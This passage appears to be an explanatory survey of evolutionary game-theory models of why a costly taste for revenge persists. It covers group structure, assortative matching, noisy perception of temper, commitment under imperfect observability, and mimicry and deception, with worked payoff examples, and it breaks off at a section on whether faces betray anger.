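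Selection against the vengeful weakens as mistakes become rarer. With one mistake in 20, the vengeful earn 0.095 less than the meek. With one in 1,000, they earn only about 0.002 less, and chance could outweigh so small a difference for a long time. *Carrot or Stick?* (Herold, 2003) notes that theorists have built evolutionary models in which threats that aren't credible survive. Others have shown that evolution leads to the subgame-perfect outcome if they take certain limits in a suitable way.

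*Carrot or Stick* (Herold 2010), a later version of the paper, studies a game in which the victim cannot opt out. A proposer either cooperates, which lowers its own payoff, or defects, and a responder who prefers to punish gives up some payoff to harm a defector. When the population has no group structure and punishers are common, proposers cooperate and punishers do as well as everyone else. But if the number of punishers falls, nothing restores it. Once there are too few, proposers defect, and the punishers lose payoff by punishing repeatedly and die out. A population without punishers recovers from any small disturbance. Herold allows one exception, which he credits to the economist Larry Samuelson. If chance tends to push the population towards equal numbers of punishers and non-punishers, and a small proportion of punishers is enough to deter defection, this drift may keep the cooperative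 state in place, though a small drift would have only a weak effect.

### Very small populations

The general argument assumes that everyone faces the same mixture of opponents. In a small population this is not quite true, because nobody can meet themselves. Huck and Oechssler used this fact to argue that, in the ultimatum game, selection can favor vengeful dispositions even when they are hidden. In Herold's account of their mechanism, a vengeful proposer is slightly less likely than a meek one to meet a vengeful responder, and so suffers slightly fewer rejections. A vengeful player loses by rejecting low offers as a responder, but if that loss is small enough, the gain as a proposer outweighs it.

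In the two-offer version of the game, with offers of 1 or 0.2 as before and everyone playing both roles, the result depends heavily on how many people are vengeful and how many are meek. In a group of five with one vengeful member, low offers have the higher expected payoff. A meek proposer has a one in four chance of meeting the vengeful person, so a low offer earns them 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35 on average. Adding the 0.2 they accept as a responder brings their total to 1.55. The vengeful person's low offer is always accepted, because everyone else is meek, and earns 1.8. They reject the low offer they receive, so their total stays at 1.8.

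The vengeful member earns 0.25 more than the others do on average, although everyone would have earned 2 in a wholly meek group. Friedman and Singh describe this as a vengeful person's ability to impair the fitness of others by more than their own. The advantage shrinks quickly as the group grows. With the same payoffs, it disappears at ten people, and in a group of 21 the vengeful member earns 1.8 while the others average 1.91.

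This kind of revenge spreads only if the members of the group compete mainly with one another. Against a neighbouring group of five meek people who each earned 2, the vengeful person's 1.8 would be a poor result. The vengeful person's success in the example doesn't come from deterrence, since the proposers keep making low offers.

### Separate groups

Herold's main model makes the opposite assumption about competition. It randomly divides a very large population into small groups whose members interact, then compares payoffs across the whole population before reshuffling the groups. Individuals play anonymously and cannot see each other's types, but proposers adjust to the mix of types in their own group. Herold calls the groups "haystacks", after the biologist John Maynard Smith's example of mice that spend the summer in separate haystacks and mix at harvest.

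A punisher never does better than a selfish responder in the same group, because proposers treat both the same and only the punisher loses by retaliating. But punishers are more likely to be in groups where proposers cooperate, because their presence helps deter defection. A punisher gains when the group has just enough punishers, including them, to deter defection.

Suppose a proposer who cooperates loses 1 and gives the responder 2, while a punisher gives up 1 to take 2 from a defector. Each group has three responders. Proposers then cooperate if at least two of the three are punishers, because the expected punishment is 4/3 with two and only 2/3 with one. Responders earn the following on average across randomly formed groups.

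| Share of punishers in the whole population | Punisher's average | Selfish responder's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.43 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 1.97 | 1.62 |

Punishers die out if they start below 20% of responders and take over if they start above it. Herold proves this pattern in general and calls the two results a "culture of laissez faire" and a "culture of punishment". Punishers lose a lot when most proposers defect and almost nothing when most cooperate, so they do better as they become more common. Mistakes change the results only slightly in this example. With a tremble rate of 0.05, the dividing line rises to about 21%, and punishers settle at about 98.6% of responders, alongside a few selfish responders who benefit from the cooperation that punishers enforce.

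This still leaves the question of how punishers could get from nothing to 20%. Herold argues that people who like to reward cooperation can make this possible. Rewarders lose almost nothing when few proposers cooperate, so they can invade a selfish population. If a rewarder gives up 1 to give a cooperative proposer 2, then in groups of three responders, rewarders do better than selfish people until they make up two thirds of the population. Most groups then contain enough rewarders for proposers to cooperate. A newly arrived punisher makes the difference between cooperation and defection in four groups out of nine, and faces defectors with no one else to deter them in only one out of nine. Punishers benefit from the cooperation without giving rewards, so they invade and eventually displace both other types, which they could not have done without the rewarders.

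This model partly relaxes observability. Proposers do not know any individual's temper, but they learn how dangerous their group is, and they must learn it quickly compared with how long the group lasts. Herold shows that they can learn this without being told the mix of tempers, as long as they mostly repeat whichever action has given them the best average result. But their learning depends on the group being stable and on one person being able to noticeably affect its character, and neither condition holds in a city of strangers.

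Friedman and Singh propose instead that social norms within small groups keep members' vengefulness near a useful level. They treat these norms as traits of the group. But somebody has to enforce the norms, and Herold objects that Friedman and Singh's earlier work on unobservable preferences implicitly assumes that people can punish non-punishers without any loss to themselves.

### Meeting one's own kind

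The assumption of random pairing can also fail, because people tend to deal with relatives, neighbours, schoolmates and those who share their religion or values. Matching is assortative when people meet their own type more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index, σ, which is the probability that a member of a very rare new type meets another member of that type. Matching is random when σ = 0, and types meet only themselves when σ = 1.

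If a rare newcomer plays *x* in a population that plays *y*, they meet their own kind with probability σ and an incumbent otherwise. Their average material payoff is therefore

(1 − σ)π(*x*, *y*) + σπ(*x*, *x*).

Alger and Weibull then consider a person who acts as if maximising (1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*), where κ is the "degree of morality". They call this type *homo moralis*. Here π(*x*, *x*) is the payoff the person would get if the other did the same thing, which Alger and Weibull relate to Kant's rule of acting only on principles that one could will for everyone. If κ equals σ, the residents maximise the quantity that decides whether a newcomer succeeds, so a newcomer can at best match them. When σ is 0, so is κ, and the residents act from ordinary self-interest. The published version of *Homo Moralis* (2013) keeps the central claim that a combination of selfishness and morality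 is evolutionarily stable when preferences are private.

Assortative matching therefore favours a preference for doing what would work well if others did it too, and it gives no special support to revenge. In the trust game, suppose that σ is 0.8, that people take either role at random, and that the residents are meek people who opt out as trusters and defect as partners. A few newcomers who trust and cooperate for moral reasons, and do not retaliate, would average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 as trusters. Vengeful newcomers would also trust and cooperate with each other, because as partners they expect to face someone like themselves and fear reprisal. But one meeting in five is with a resident who defects, and retaliating raises their loss in those meetings from 1 to 3, so they average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Both kinds of newcomer do better than the residents, who get about 0, but the moral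 kind does better than the vengeful kind whenever it meets a defector.

*Homo moralis* can still look vengeful to others. Alger and Weibull say that such a person may reject positive offers in the ultimatum game, so the proposer could not easily tell whether a rejection came from morality or anger. Copies of one AI model that deal mainly with each other would have a high σ, but their rejections would also be hard to interpret.

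### Reactions that nobody tests

The last assumption is that people have correct beliefs. Gamba doubts this holds in games where players move in turn, since someone watching such a game sees what the players did but not what they would have done if play had gone differently. She replaces Nash equilibrium with self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone does what is best given their beliefs, which may be wrong as long as nothing they see contradicts them. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton make the related objection that indirect evolutionary models artificially assume that agents always play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences.

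Gamba's example concerns altruists in a three-stage centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. If the first player stops at once, the payoffs are (1, 0). If the second player stops next, the payoffs are (0, 2). If both pass, the first player can stop for (3, 1) or pass again for (2, 4). Altruists, who want the largest total, always pass. Selfish players who think that others are unlikely to pass stop at their first opportunity, so those who move first never learn how many second players would have passed.

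If *q* is the share of altruists and everyone is equally likely to take either role, an altruist averages 3*q* and a selfish person averages 0.5 + *q*. Altruists therefore increase their share when *q* is above 25%. Altruism spreads because selfish people keep making the mistake of stopping immediately when they move first. If *q* is above a third, they could do better by experimenting, since passing and then stopping would average 3*q* instead of 1.

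Gamba does not apply the idea to avengers, but it fits the trust game. Suppose that some people are always trusters and all wrongly believe that only 40% of partners will cooperate. A meek truster expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from trusting and opts out. A vengeful truster expects some satisfaction from punishing a defector, which raises the utility of a betrayal from −1 to −0.23. If vengeful trusters count this satisfaction when deciding whether to trust (Friedman and Singh's calculation leaves it out), they expect about 0.26 from trusting and do so. Only vengeful trusters then trust, so their partners have good reason to cooperate. The vengeful get 1 and the meek get 0, although no partner can see anyone's temper.

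This would last only as long as the meek did not learn from experience. With a tremble rate of 0.05, a meek truster trusts by accident in about one meeting in 20, and the partner nearly always cooperates. After a few such accidents, the meek would start trusting on purpose. They would then be treated the same as the vengeful and lose less when a partner defected by mistake.

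## When it is seen imperfectly

Partners usually have some idea of a truster's temper but aren't certain of it. Someone who has heard one story about an old quarrel will sometimes cheat a truster who turns out to be vengeful, and sometimes cooperate with one who would never have retaliated. Friedman and Singh's noisy trust game models this situation. Suppose again that punishing a partner lowers the truster's own payoff by 0.5 per unit of harm inflicted, that vengeful trusters have *v* = 2, and that one action in 20 is a mistake. Each partner now also judges whether the truster is vengeful or meek. This judgment is wrong one time in ten, and the partner cannot tell when.

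### A partner who is wrong one time in ten

The partner still does better by cooperating if the chance that the truster is vengeful exceeds 25%. The partner can estimate that chance from the impression, the share of vengeful people in the population, and the fact that this truster chose to trust.

Suppose that 1% of trusters are vengeful and intend to trust, while the rest are meek and intend to opt out. Out of 100,000 trusters, 1,000 are vengeful, and 855 of them both trust and look vengeful. Of the 99,000 meek, 4,950 trust by accident, and 495 of those look vengeful. A truster who trusts and looks vengeful therefore has a 63% chance of being vengeful, so the partner should cooperate. If a truster trusts but looks meek, the chance is only 2%, so the partner should defect.

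A vengeful truster then meets a defection 14% of the time, either because the partner has misjudged them or because the partner has slipped. Their average payoff is

0.95 × (0.86 × 1 − 0.14 × 3) = 0.418.

The meek trust only by accident and usually regret it, so they average −0.036. As long as vengeful people are rare and partners judge by appearances, the vengeful do much better than the meek.

As the vengeful become more common, more of the trusters who look meek are vengeful people whom partners have misjudged. Once the vengeful share passes 13.6%, partners no longer do best by always cheating trusters who look meek, and some of the meek begin to trust on purpose. Above 75%, even a truster who looks meek has more than a 25% chance of being vengeful, so partners cooperate with everyone and the vengeful lose their advantage.

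| Vengeful share of trusters | How partners treat those who trust | Vengeful average | Meek average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6% | Defect on all | −0.140 | −0.045 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Cooperate with those who look vengeful, defect on the rest | 0.418 | −0.036 |
| Above 75% | Cooperate with all | 0.760 | 0.855 |

The first two rows overlap because expectations can sustain either pattern. If vengeful trusters expect every partner to defect, they opt out too. Both types then trust only by accident, so trusting is no longer a sign of vengefulness. With 1% of the population vengeful, a truster who trusts and looks vengeful has only about an 8% chance of being vengeful, so partners do better by defecting.

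Partners must judge a strongly vengeful truster more accurately than a mildly vengeful one for trusting to be worthwhile. With *v* = 2, the truster gets 1 if a partner cooperates and −3 if the partner defects, so trusting is worthwhile only if fewer than a quarter of partners defect. Allowing for slips, partners who go by appearances must misjudge vengeful trusters less than about 22% of the time. With *v* = 0.6, the limit is about 37%, because a milder truster loses less when a partner misjudges it.

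### How both types survive

If the mix of types can change, only the first pattern in the table can last, and only when the vengeful have disappeared. The vengeful become more common when partners go by appearances and less common when partners cooperate with everyone. Friedman and Singh therefore look for a long-run equilibrium that meets three conditions. Everyone responds as well as possible to what they believe, everyone draws correct inferences from what they see, and the surviving types earn the same, with no other type able to earn more. They compare the last condition to a competitive market, in which firms enter and leave until profits are equal.

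In the example, vengeful and meek trusters can have equal payoffs when exactly 75% of trusters are vengeful. At that share, partners do equally well whether they cheat or cooperate with a truster who looks meek, so some can cheat while others cooperate. If partners intend to cheat such trusters about 8% of the time, they defect on meek trusters who trust them 11.4% of the time and on vengeful ones 5.7% of the time. Each defection lowers a vengeful truster's payoff by 4 and a meek truster's by 2, so both types lose the same amount on average and have an average payoff of 0.73.

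This calculation holds *v* at 2, but in the long run the strength of the temper adjusts as well. Friedman and Singh identify two opposing effects of a higher *v*. The perception effect is that partners recognise a stronger temper more easily and so defect on it less. The cost effect is that a stronger temper makes the truster give up more after each defection that still occurs. To weigh the two, they assume that partners misjudge a truster with temper *v* with probability

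A(*v*) = 0.5 exp(−*kv*²),

where *k* measures the precision of perception. If *v* is close to zero, the partner's impression is no better than a coin toss, and it improves quickly as *v* rises.

With *k* = 0.5, the two effects balance at a *v* of about 1.40. When vengeful trusters trust, they face defection about 6.3% of the time. Raising *v* by 0.1 would lower their payoff by a further 0.1 for each defection, or about 0.0063 per meeting. It would also lower the chance of a defection by about 0.0019. Since each defection lowers the truster's payoff by 3.4, this would raise the payoff by about 0.0063 per meeting. The paper's equations give the following results for three levels of precision.

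| Precision, *k* | Equilibrium temper, *v* | Chance of misjudging a truster | Vengeful share | Average payoff of both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 7% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 14% | 66% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 19% | 71% | 0.75 |

More precise perception lowers the equilibrium level of vengefulness, because a truster no longer needs a violent temper to be recognised as vengeful. Friedman and Singh also find that partners make more errors in equilibrium as perception becomes more precise, because the milder tempers that result are harder to tell from meekness. Evidence that people often misjudge each other's tempers therefore does not necessarily mean that they are bad at reading them.

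The equilibrium temper depends only on *k*. A higher rate of mistakes makes partners act on appearances more often, and a higher cost of punishment raises the share of people who are vengeful, but neither changes how vengeful those people are. The equilibrium disappears if the rate of mistakes is above about 23% when *k* is 0.5, or about 13% when *k* is 0.1. It also disappears if *k* is above about 0.61, because the point where the two effects balance is then no longer a maximum.

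The equilibrium is less secure than the definition suggests. Friedman and Singh prove that small changes in temper do not help, but larger ones can. With *k* = 0.5, their formula gives a truster with *v* = 0.5 an average of about 0.76, slightly more than the 0.75 that both surviving types earn. This happens because, in the model, partners see someone with no taste for revenge as meek 81% of the time, but someone with a slight taste for it only about half the time. A more natural assumption would make the second figure close to the first. Friedman and Singh also leave open whether a population would reach the equilibrium, although in their simulations, populations that start nearby settle around it on average over time.

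### A population that starts meek

The second long-run equilibrium contains only meek trusters. They intend to opt out, partners would defect if trusted, and apart from rare double mistakes nobody gains anything. Friedman and Singh show that this equilibrium exists in their model for every level of precision, cost of punishment and rate of mistakes, while the equilibrium in which both types survive exists only for some of these values.

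Friedman and Singh (2004) call the difficulty of leaving the meek state the threshold problem. If selection changes temper gradually, as it usually changes height or running speed, people in a meek population would first have to become slightly vengeful. But slightly vengeful people do worse than meek ones. Someone with *v* = 0.2 deters nobody and loses 0.2 more than a meek person whenever they trust by accident and the other player defects. Their average payoff is −0.0545, against −0.045 for the meek. At *v* = 0.4 it falls to −0.064. Selection therefore pushes temper back towards zero before it can reach 0.5, where deterrence begins.

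Better eyesight would not solve this part of the problem, since a partner who sees a temper of 0.2 perfectly will still defect.

A newcomer might instead arrive with *v* = 2. With perfect visibility, they would earn 1 from the start. With noise, partners have to allow for how rare vengeful people are. If one truster in 1,000 is vengeful, someone who trusts and looks vengeful has at most about a 15% chance of being so, even if trusting is itself a sign of vengefulness. Partners therefore defect, and the newcomer does worse than the meek. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% lowers the share of vengeful people needed for partners to take a vengeful look seriously from about 0.2% to about 0.02%, but some minimum remains as long as there are any errors.

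Friedman and Singh suggest that vengefulness could begin in small groups, where people meet repeatedly and even weak vengefulness can add to the ordinary fear of losing a customer or a friend. If δ, the weight on the next round, is 0.4, cooperating forever is worth about 1.67 to a partner, who would rather cheat once for 2. If the truster has *v* = 0.2 and inflicts 0.4 units of harm in return, cheating is worth only 1.6, and the partner cooperates. A *v* of 0.2 would not deter strangers, but once selection within groups has raised *v* above 0.5, it can deter outsiders too.

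This is a plausible solution, but it requires that people who became vengeful among neighbours stay vengeful among strangers. It also relies on conditions that the large-population model deliberately leaves out, so the noisy trust game alone explains how a taste for revenge can persist, but not how it began.

### A signal that is either complete or absent

In Friedman and Singh's model, partners always have an impression of a player's disposition but never know whether it is right. In Dekel and colleagues' model, a player learns the opponent's preferences exactly with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing. The player knows which has happened but not what the opponent has learned.

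Most of the earlier conclusions about outcomes in which everyone takes the same action still hold after small changes in observability. An inefficient outcome is still unstable when *p* is close enough to 1, and an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs is still unstable when *p* is close enough to 0. An outcome that is both efficient and a strict equilibrium is stable at every *p*, because newcomers lose by behaving differently towards the incumbents and cannot do better with each other.

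The exception is an equilibrium that is strict but inefficient, which may become unstable as soon as *p* is above zero. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a coordination game, where two players do best by choosing the same action. If both choose the worse action, each gets 2, and if both choose the better one, each gets 6. If they choose differently, they get 5 in total, and most of it goes to the player who chose the worse action.

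Suppose that everyone chooses the worse action, and that newcomers choose the better one only when they recognise another newcomer. Against incumbents they earn 2, like everyone else. When two newcomers meet, both recognise the other with probability *p*², exactly one does with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and neither does with probability (1 − *p*)². Their average payoff is

6*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *p*)² = 2 + *p* + 3*p*².

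They earn 3*p*² + *p* more than the incumbents, who earn 2, so they do better whenever *p* is above zero. When *p* = 0.1, they average 2.13.

The result depends on mismatched pairs, in which only one newcomer recognises the other, producing a total of 5, more than the incumbents' 4. When *p* is small, recognition between newcomers is usually one-sided, so these pairs matter most. If a mismatched pair produced only 3, newcomers would average 2 − *p* + 5*p*² against each other and would gain only when *p* was above 20%. A small amount of observability therefore destabilises some inefficient equilibria but not others.

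Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma needs much more visibility and is stable only at *p* = 1. As explained earlier, the type that sustains cooperation under full visibility cooperates only with opponents who are certain to cooperate. If *p* is 0.99, members of a population of this type cannot see their opponent's type in one meeting out of 100. Once a few cheats have arrived, an unidentified opponent is no longer certain to cooperate, so members defect in those meetings and universal cooperation ends. A more tolerant type would not last either, because entrants could exploit its tolerance just as they can under full visibility.

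Imperfect observation does less harm in the trust game, because a truster can punish after the event and so doesn't need certainty. Leaving mistakes aside, imagine a single truster with *v* = 2 in a meek population, whose partner learns their temper exactly with probability *p* and otherwise assumes they are meek. Trusting brings 1 with probability *p* and −3 with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 75%. For a truster with *v* = 0.6 the figure is about 62%. An avenger can therefore succeed however rare avengers are, because a partner who has learned their temper has no reason to suspect an error. Friedman and Singh's model assumes that every impression might be wrong, so partners disbelieve a strongly vengeful newcomer, who then fails.

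### Commitments that others see through noise

A vengeful temper is a kind of commitment, and economists have long argued about whether a commitment keeps its value when others see it imperfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) considered a game in which the second player sees the first player's move with some noise, and concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

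The payoffs in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), an experiment based on Bagwell's example, illustrate the reasoning. A leader chooses action A or B, and then a follower chooses A or B.

| Leader's action | Follower chooses A (leader, follower) | Follower chooses B (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4.80, 2.40) | (1.60, 0.80) |
| B | (6.40, 3.20) | (3.20, 4.80) |

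The follower always does best by matching the leader. If the follower can see the leader's action, the leader chooses A and gets 4.80. But if the follower's choice were fixed, whatever it was, the leader would get 1.60 more by choosing B.

Suppose that the follower receives a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is sure that the leader has chosen A should treat a signal of B as an error and choose A anyway. But then the leader can choose B without changing the follower's choice and collect 6.40, so the follower was wrong to be sure. If neither player can randomize, the only equilibrium is for both to choose B, which gives the leader 3.20, the same outcome as if the follower had received no signal.

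Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on excluding strategies that involve chance. They show that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. In this equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game, the leader chooses A 99% of the time. The follower always chooses A after a signal of A, and about 49% of the time after a signal of B. A signal of B is as likely to reflect a real choice of B as an error, so the follower has reason to take it seriously. The leader's average payoff is about 4.78, close to the original 4.80.

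Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students, who played five rounds against a new opponent each time. By the last round, 19 leaders out of 20 chose A when the signal was wrong 1% of the time. When it was wrong 10% of the time, 14 out of 20 did, the same number as when the signal was perfect. Fewer leaders chose A at first under the heavier noise, and the number rose as they gained experience. This is good evidence that commitment does not collapse in a simple game with practised players. The game involved only two actions and small sums, though, and the leaders chose an action each round instead of having a fixed temper.

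The reply to Bagwell has a close parallel in the noisy trust game. If every truster were vengeful, a partner would treat any sign of meekness as a mistake and cooperate. Meek newcomers would then get the benefits of deterrence without the losses from taking revenge, just as a leader would benefit from secretly choosing B. An entirely vengeful population therefore cannot last. Like the leader's occasional choice of B, the meek minority in Friedman and Singh's equilibrium gives partners a reason to pay attention to what they see. But a truster cannot change temper between meetings. While both types are present, partners can learn something from appearances, and Bagwell's argument applies only as the population changes.

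*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that when players may use mixed strategies and first-stage moves are observed with slight noise, almost all two-stage games have equilibria close to at least one of the subgame-perfect outcomes without noise. This can fail if the payoffs contain exact ties.

Observation can also be accurate but costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, a small cost of looking at the leader's action makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if nobody could look. A follower who already expects a certain action has no reason to check it, and the leader can exploit this. Commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that it also keeps its full value in a mixed equilibrium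 if the follower can choose the precision of a costly signal. In Friedman and Singh's model, partners form their impressions at no cost. If investigating each truster had even a small cost, the case for a lasting taste for revenge would need a separate argument.

### Which results depend on the kind of noise

The equilibrium in which vengeful and meek trusters coexist depends on how quickly errors decline as temper increases. Friedman and Singh find that it survives under several assumptions besides their main one, including some in which the error rate falls exponentially. It does not survive if the error rate is 1/(2 + *kv*), which falls much more slowly. A vengeful truster loses 2 + *v* from each defection, so the expected loss from misjudgement is proportional to (2 + *v*)/(2 + *kv*). If *k* is below 1, this ratio rises with *v*, and a stronger temper loses the truster more through the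 remaining errors than it saves by preventing others. If *k* is 1 or more, the two types cannot earn the same. Friedman and Singh tentatively conclude that deterrence fails if violent people are too easy to mistake for meek ones.

Whether more than one outcome is possible also depends on the noise. In Friedman and Singh's model, when vengeful people make up between 0.2% and 3.6% of the population, the result can be either mutual distrust or trust that depends on the partner's appearance. In *Dynamically stable preferences* (2020), players receive noisy signals of both their own bias and their opponent's, and only one outcome is possible if the signals are accurate enough. That model covers symmetric games with two actions, so it doesn't show which outcome trusters and partners would reach, but it is a reason not to assume that imperfect perception generally allows several outcomes.

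The stability of a population without deterrence is more robust. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015) studies the prisoner's dilemma with another kind of information, a limited view of the partner's general behaviour, and proves that defection is evolutionarily stable at any level of observability and behavioural noise. In the trust game, a slight taste for revenge does not deter even a partner who sees it perfectly, so even a perfect signal would not let vengefulness grow from nothing by small steps among strangers.

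## Faking anger, hiding it and reading it in people

In the noisy trust game, partners misjudge trusters only by accident, but some trusters would gain from being misjudged. A partner cooperates because of what the truster seems likely to do, and revenge lowers the truster's payoff only if the truster takes it. A truster who looks vengeful but never retaliates therefore gets the protection without the loss.

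According to Friedman and Singh, the economist Larry Samuelson asked in 2001 whether unselfish preferences could emerge against a full range of alternatives, and whether they could when others see them imperfectly. He doubted that preferences could stay perfectly visible, because evolution favours people who can appear more committed than they are. The objection applies to kindness as well as anger. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) describes mimics who signal a taste for cooperation and then defect on anyone who cooperates with them.

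Heller and Mohlin also quote a later passage that Samuelson wrote with Arthur Robson, who devised the secret-handshake story. Those who treat preferences as visible usually argue that people give themselves away by a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes. Robson and Samuelson answer that such signs, and their connection with feelings, are themselves products of evolution. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible," they write, given how often animals and people mislead one another. They want a single model in which preferences, signals about preferences and reactions to those signals all evolve.

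The models described so far fail that test, because the theorist sets how accurately people can read each other's dispositions, and meek trusters have no way to learn to fake anger.

### Monarchs and Viceroys

Friedman and Singh call this the Viceroy problem, after a butterfly. Monarchs feed on toxic milkweed, which makes them unpleasant to eat, and birds learn to avoid butterflies with their bright markings. The Viceroy, an unrelated species, has evolved almost identical markings. On this account, it gets the same protection without having to eat toxic plants.

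The payoffs in the trust game show how strong the temptation is. With the same tremble rate and tempers as before, a perfect mimic, who looks vengeful but never punishes, averages 0.855 if partners cooperate with anyone who looks vengeful. That is 0.095 more than a genuine avenger's 0.760, and 0.90 more than the −0.045 of a meek truster who looks meek. (Friedman and Singh's own approximations put these gains at 0.15 and 0.95.)

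If types multiply in proportion to their payoffs, mimics who start as 1% of a vengeful population will outnumber the avengers by more than three to one in the 49th generation. Partners would then do better to cheat everyone who looks vengeful.

Butterflies do not necessarily reach that point. Viceroys do well while they are scarce, but once they are common, a hungry bird gains by tasting whatever it catches and spitting out the ones that taste bad. Friedman and Singh think both species could persist if Monarchs survive being spat out. Otherwise, the Monarchs might migrate ahead of the Viceroys, or the Viceroys might become unpalatable too. Friedman and Singh found the field evidence for all three possibilities inconclusive.

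In the trust game, a hidden temper deters nobody. The truster with *v* = 4, who prefers a cheat to an honest partner, would still want to look harmless, but selection would work against such trusters.

### Policing the imitators

Friedman and Singh's solution relies on small groups. People who deal with each other repeatedly, and gossip, soon find out who retaliates and who only looks angry, so faking a vengeful disposition fails within the group. Strangers, like the questioner on the Indian train, have to judge a person by the reputation of their group.

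The problem now arises within the group, because each member can gain from its fierce reputation without being vengeful themselves. Friedman and Singh suppose that the group has a norm, a level of vengefulness *v*ₙ that members ought to show towards outsiders, and that falling short of it lowers a member's status. Status decides who gets first choice of house sites, fishing holes or marriage partners. A member who falls short by *x* loses *x*²/(2*t*), where *t* is the group's tolerance.

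When avenging a wrong, a member saves one unit for every unit by which their temper *v* falls below the norm *v*ₙ. If the shortfall is *x* and the tolerance is *t*, the marginal loss of status is *x*/*t*, which reaches 1 when *x* equals *t*. Members therefore settle at *v* = *v*ₙ − *t*. If the norm is 3 and the tolerance is 1, they settle at a temper of 2, saving 1 on each reprisal and losing 0.5 in status. The group gets less revenge than it demands, and over a longer period the norm shifts until the actual amount of revenge suits the group.

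Outsiders may still copy the group's outward signs. A signal that is hard to send can help prevent this. Friedman and Singh give the example of tattoos, which might be too painful for anyone who is not tough, although they note that in some conditions tough people and others send the same signal. Groups can also punish impostors. In Indian villages, codes of dress and bodily decoration have kept lower castes from passing as higher ones, but such codes are hard to enforce in towns, and mimicry is more common there. Because punishing impostors is a burden on those who do it, a group must also stop its members from leaving that job to others.

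All of this requires groups with stable membership and a known reputation. Friedman and Singh, whose 2009 model has no groups, acknowledge that the problem remains open for large, unstructured populations.

### When deception has a price

Heller and Mohlin address part of Robson and Samuelson's demand. Each person in their model has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and both evolve. Each level above the lowest reduces a person's material payoff further, for example because learning to manipulate people takes time away from other skills.

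When two people meet and one is more sophisticated, that person has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences exactly and can make the victim believe anything about the deceiver's next move. The victim then makes the best choice given that false belief. If the deception fails, or if the two are equally sophisticated, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium based on them.

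In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and a lone defector gets 2. Everyone cooperates with people who are certain to cooperate and defects on the rest. A deceiver who convinces a cooperator that they will cooperate too can defect and get 2. If the deception fails, the best they can do is cooperate and get 1. Heller and Mohlin define the gain from deviating as the most that a player can add to their payoff by changing only their own action, so the gain here is 1.

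Heller and Mohlin compare this gain with the *effective cost of deception*, the cost of the extra sophistication divided by the chance that it deceives someone at the lowest level. Suppose the extra sophistication costs 0.3.

- If it deceives half the time, the effective cost is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which is below the gain of 1. A deceiver averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 1.2, while cooperators get 1 from each other. Deceivers spread and cooperation breaks down.
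- If it deceives a fifth of the time, the effective cost is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. A deceiver averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.9, and cooperation survives.

At this cost, deception is worthwhile if it works more than 30% of the time. When several levels of sophistication are available, the one with the lowest ratio of cost to success rate determines whether cooperation survives. A level that costs 0.6 and deceives 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.75, so it would destroy the cooperation that the clumsier deceivers could not.

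Heller and Mohlin prove the general rule for games without ties in their payoffs, provided that players have some action that holds any opponent below the efficient payoff. An outcome is stable only if it is efficient and the gain from deviating is no greater than the effective cost of deception. If an efficient outcome is a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, nobody gains by deviating, so it is stable however easy deception is. If the efficient outcome does not meet this condition, the population never settles. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that it may cycle between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and periods when people of differing sophistication play inefficiently.

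In a stable population of this kind, nobody is sophisticated, because everyone takes the same action and so nobody would gain from being able to deceive. Deceivers matter only because they could enter the population.

The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that victims never allow for the possibility that a convincing story is a lie, which makes deception very powerful. The second, which favours cooperation, is that people who are not deceived see each other perfectly. If this assumption fails even slightly, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable however large a burden deception places on the deceiver, which agrees with Dekel and colleagues' result for a world without deceivers.

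The theorem does not cover the trust game, because games in which players move in turn usually contain ties. A similar calculation still shows how good a mimic has to be. Suppose that a meek truster who acts angry fools a share *q* of partners, who then cooperate, while the rest see through the act and defect. The mimic cannot tell these partners apart, and so always intends to trust. Their average payoff is 0.855*q* − 0.855(1 − *q*), or 0.855(2*q* − 1).

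The mimic's payoff exceeds the genuine avenger's 0.760 only if the mimic fools more than 17 out of 18 partners. It exceeds the honest meek truster's −0.045 if the mimic fools about 47% of partners, ignoring any effort of keeping up the act. A mediocre actor therefore has reason to pretend, but only an excellent one can displace genuine avengers. Both figures assume that partners always recognise a genuine avenger. If partners doubt genuine avengers too, the avenger's lead shrinks.

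### Do faces give anger away?

According to Frank's theory, emotions show in ways that people cannot fully control. If so, meek people should have trouble passing as vengeful, and strangers should be able to pick out those who will retaliate.

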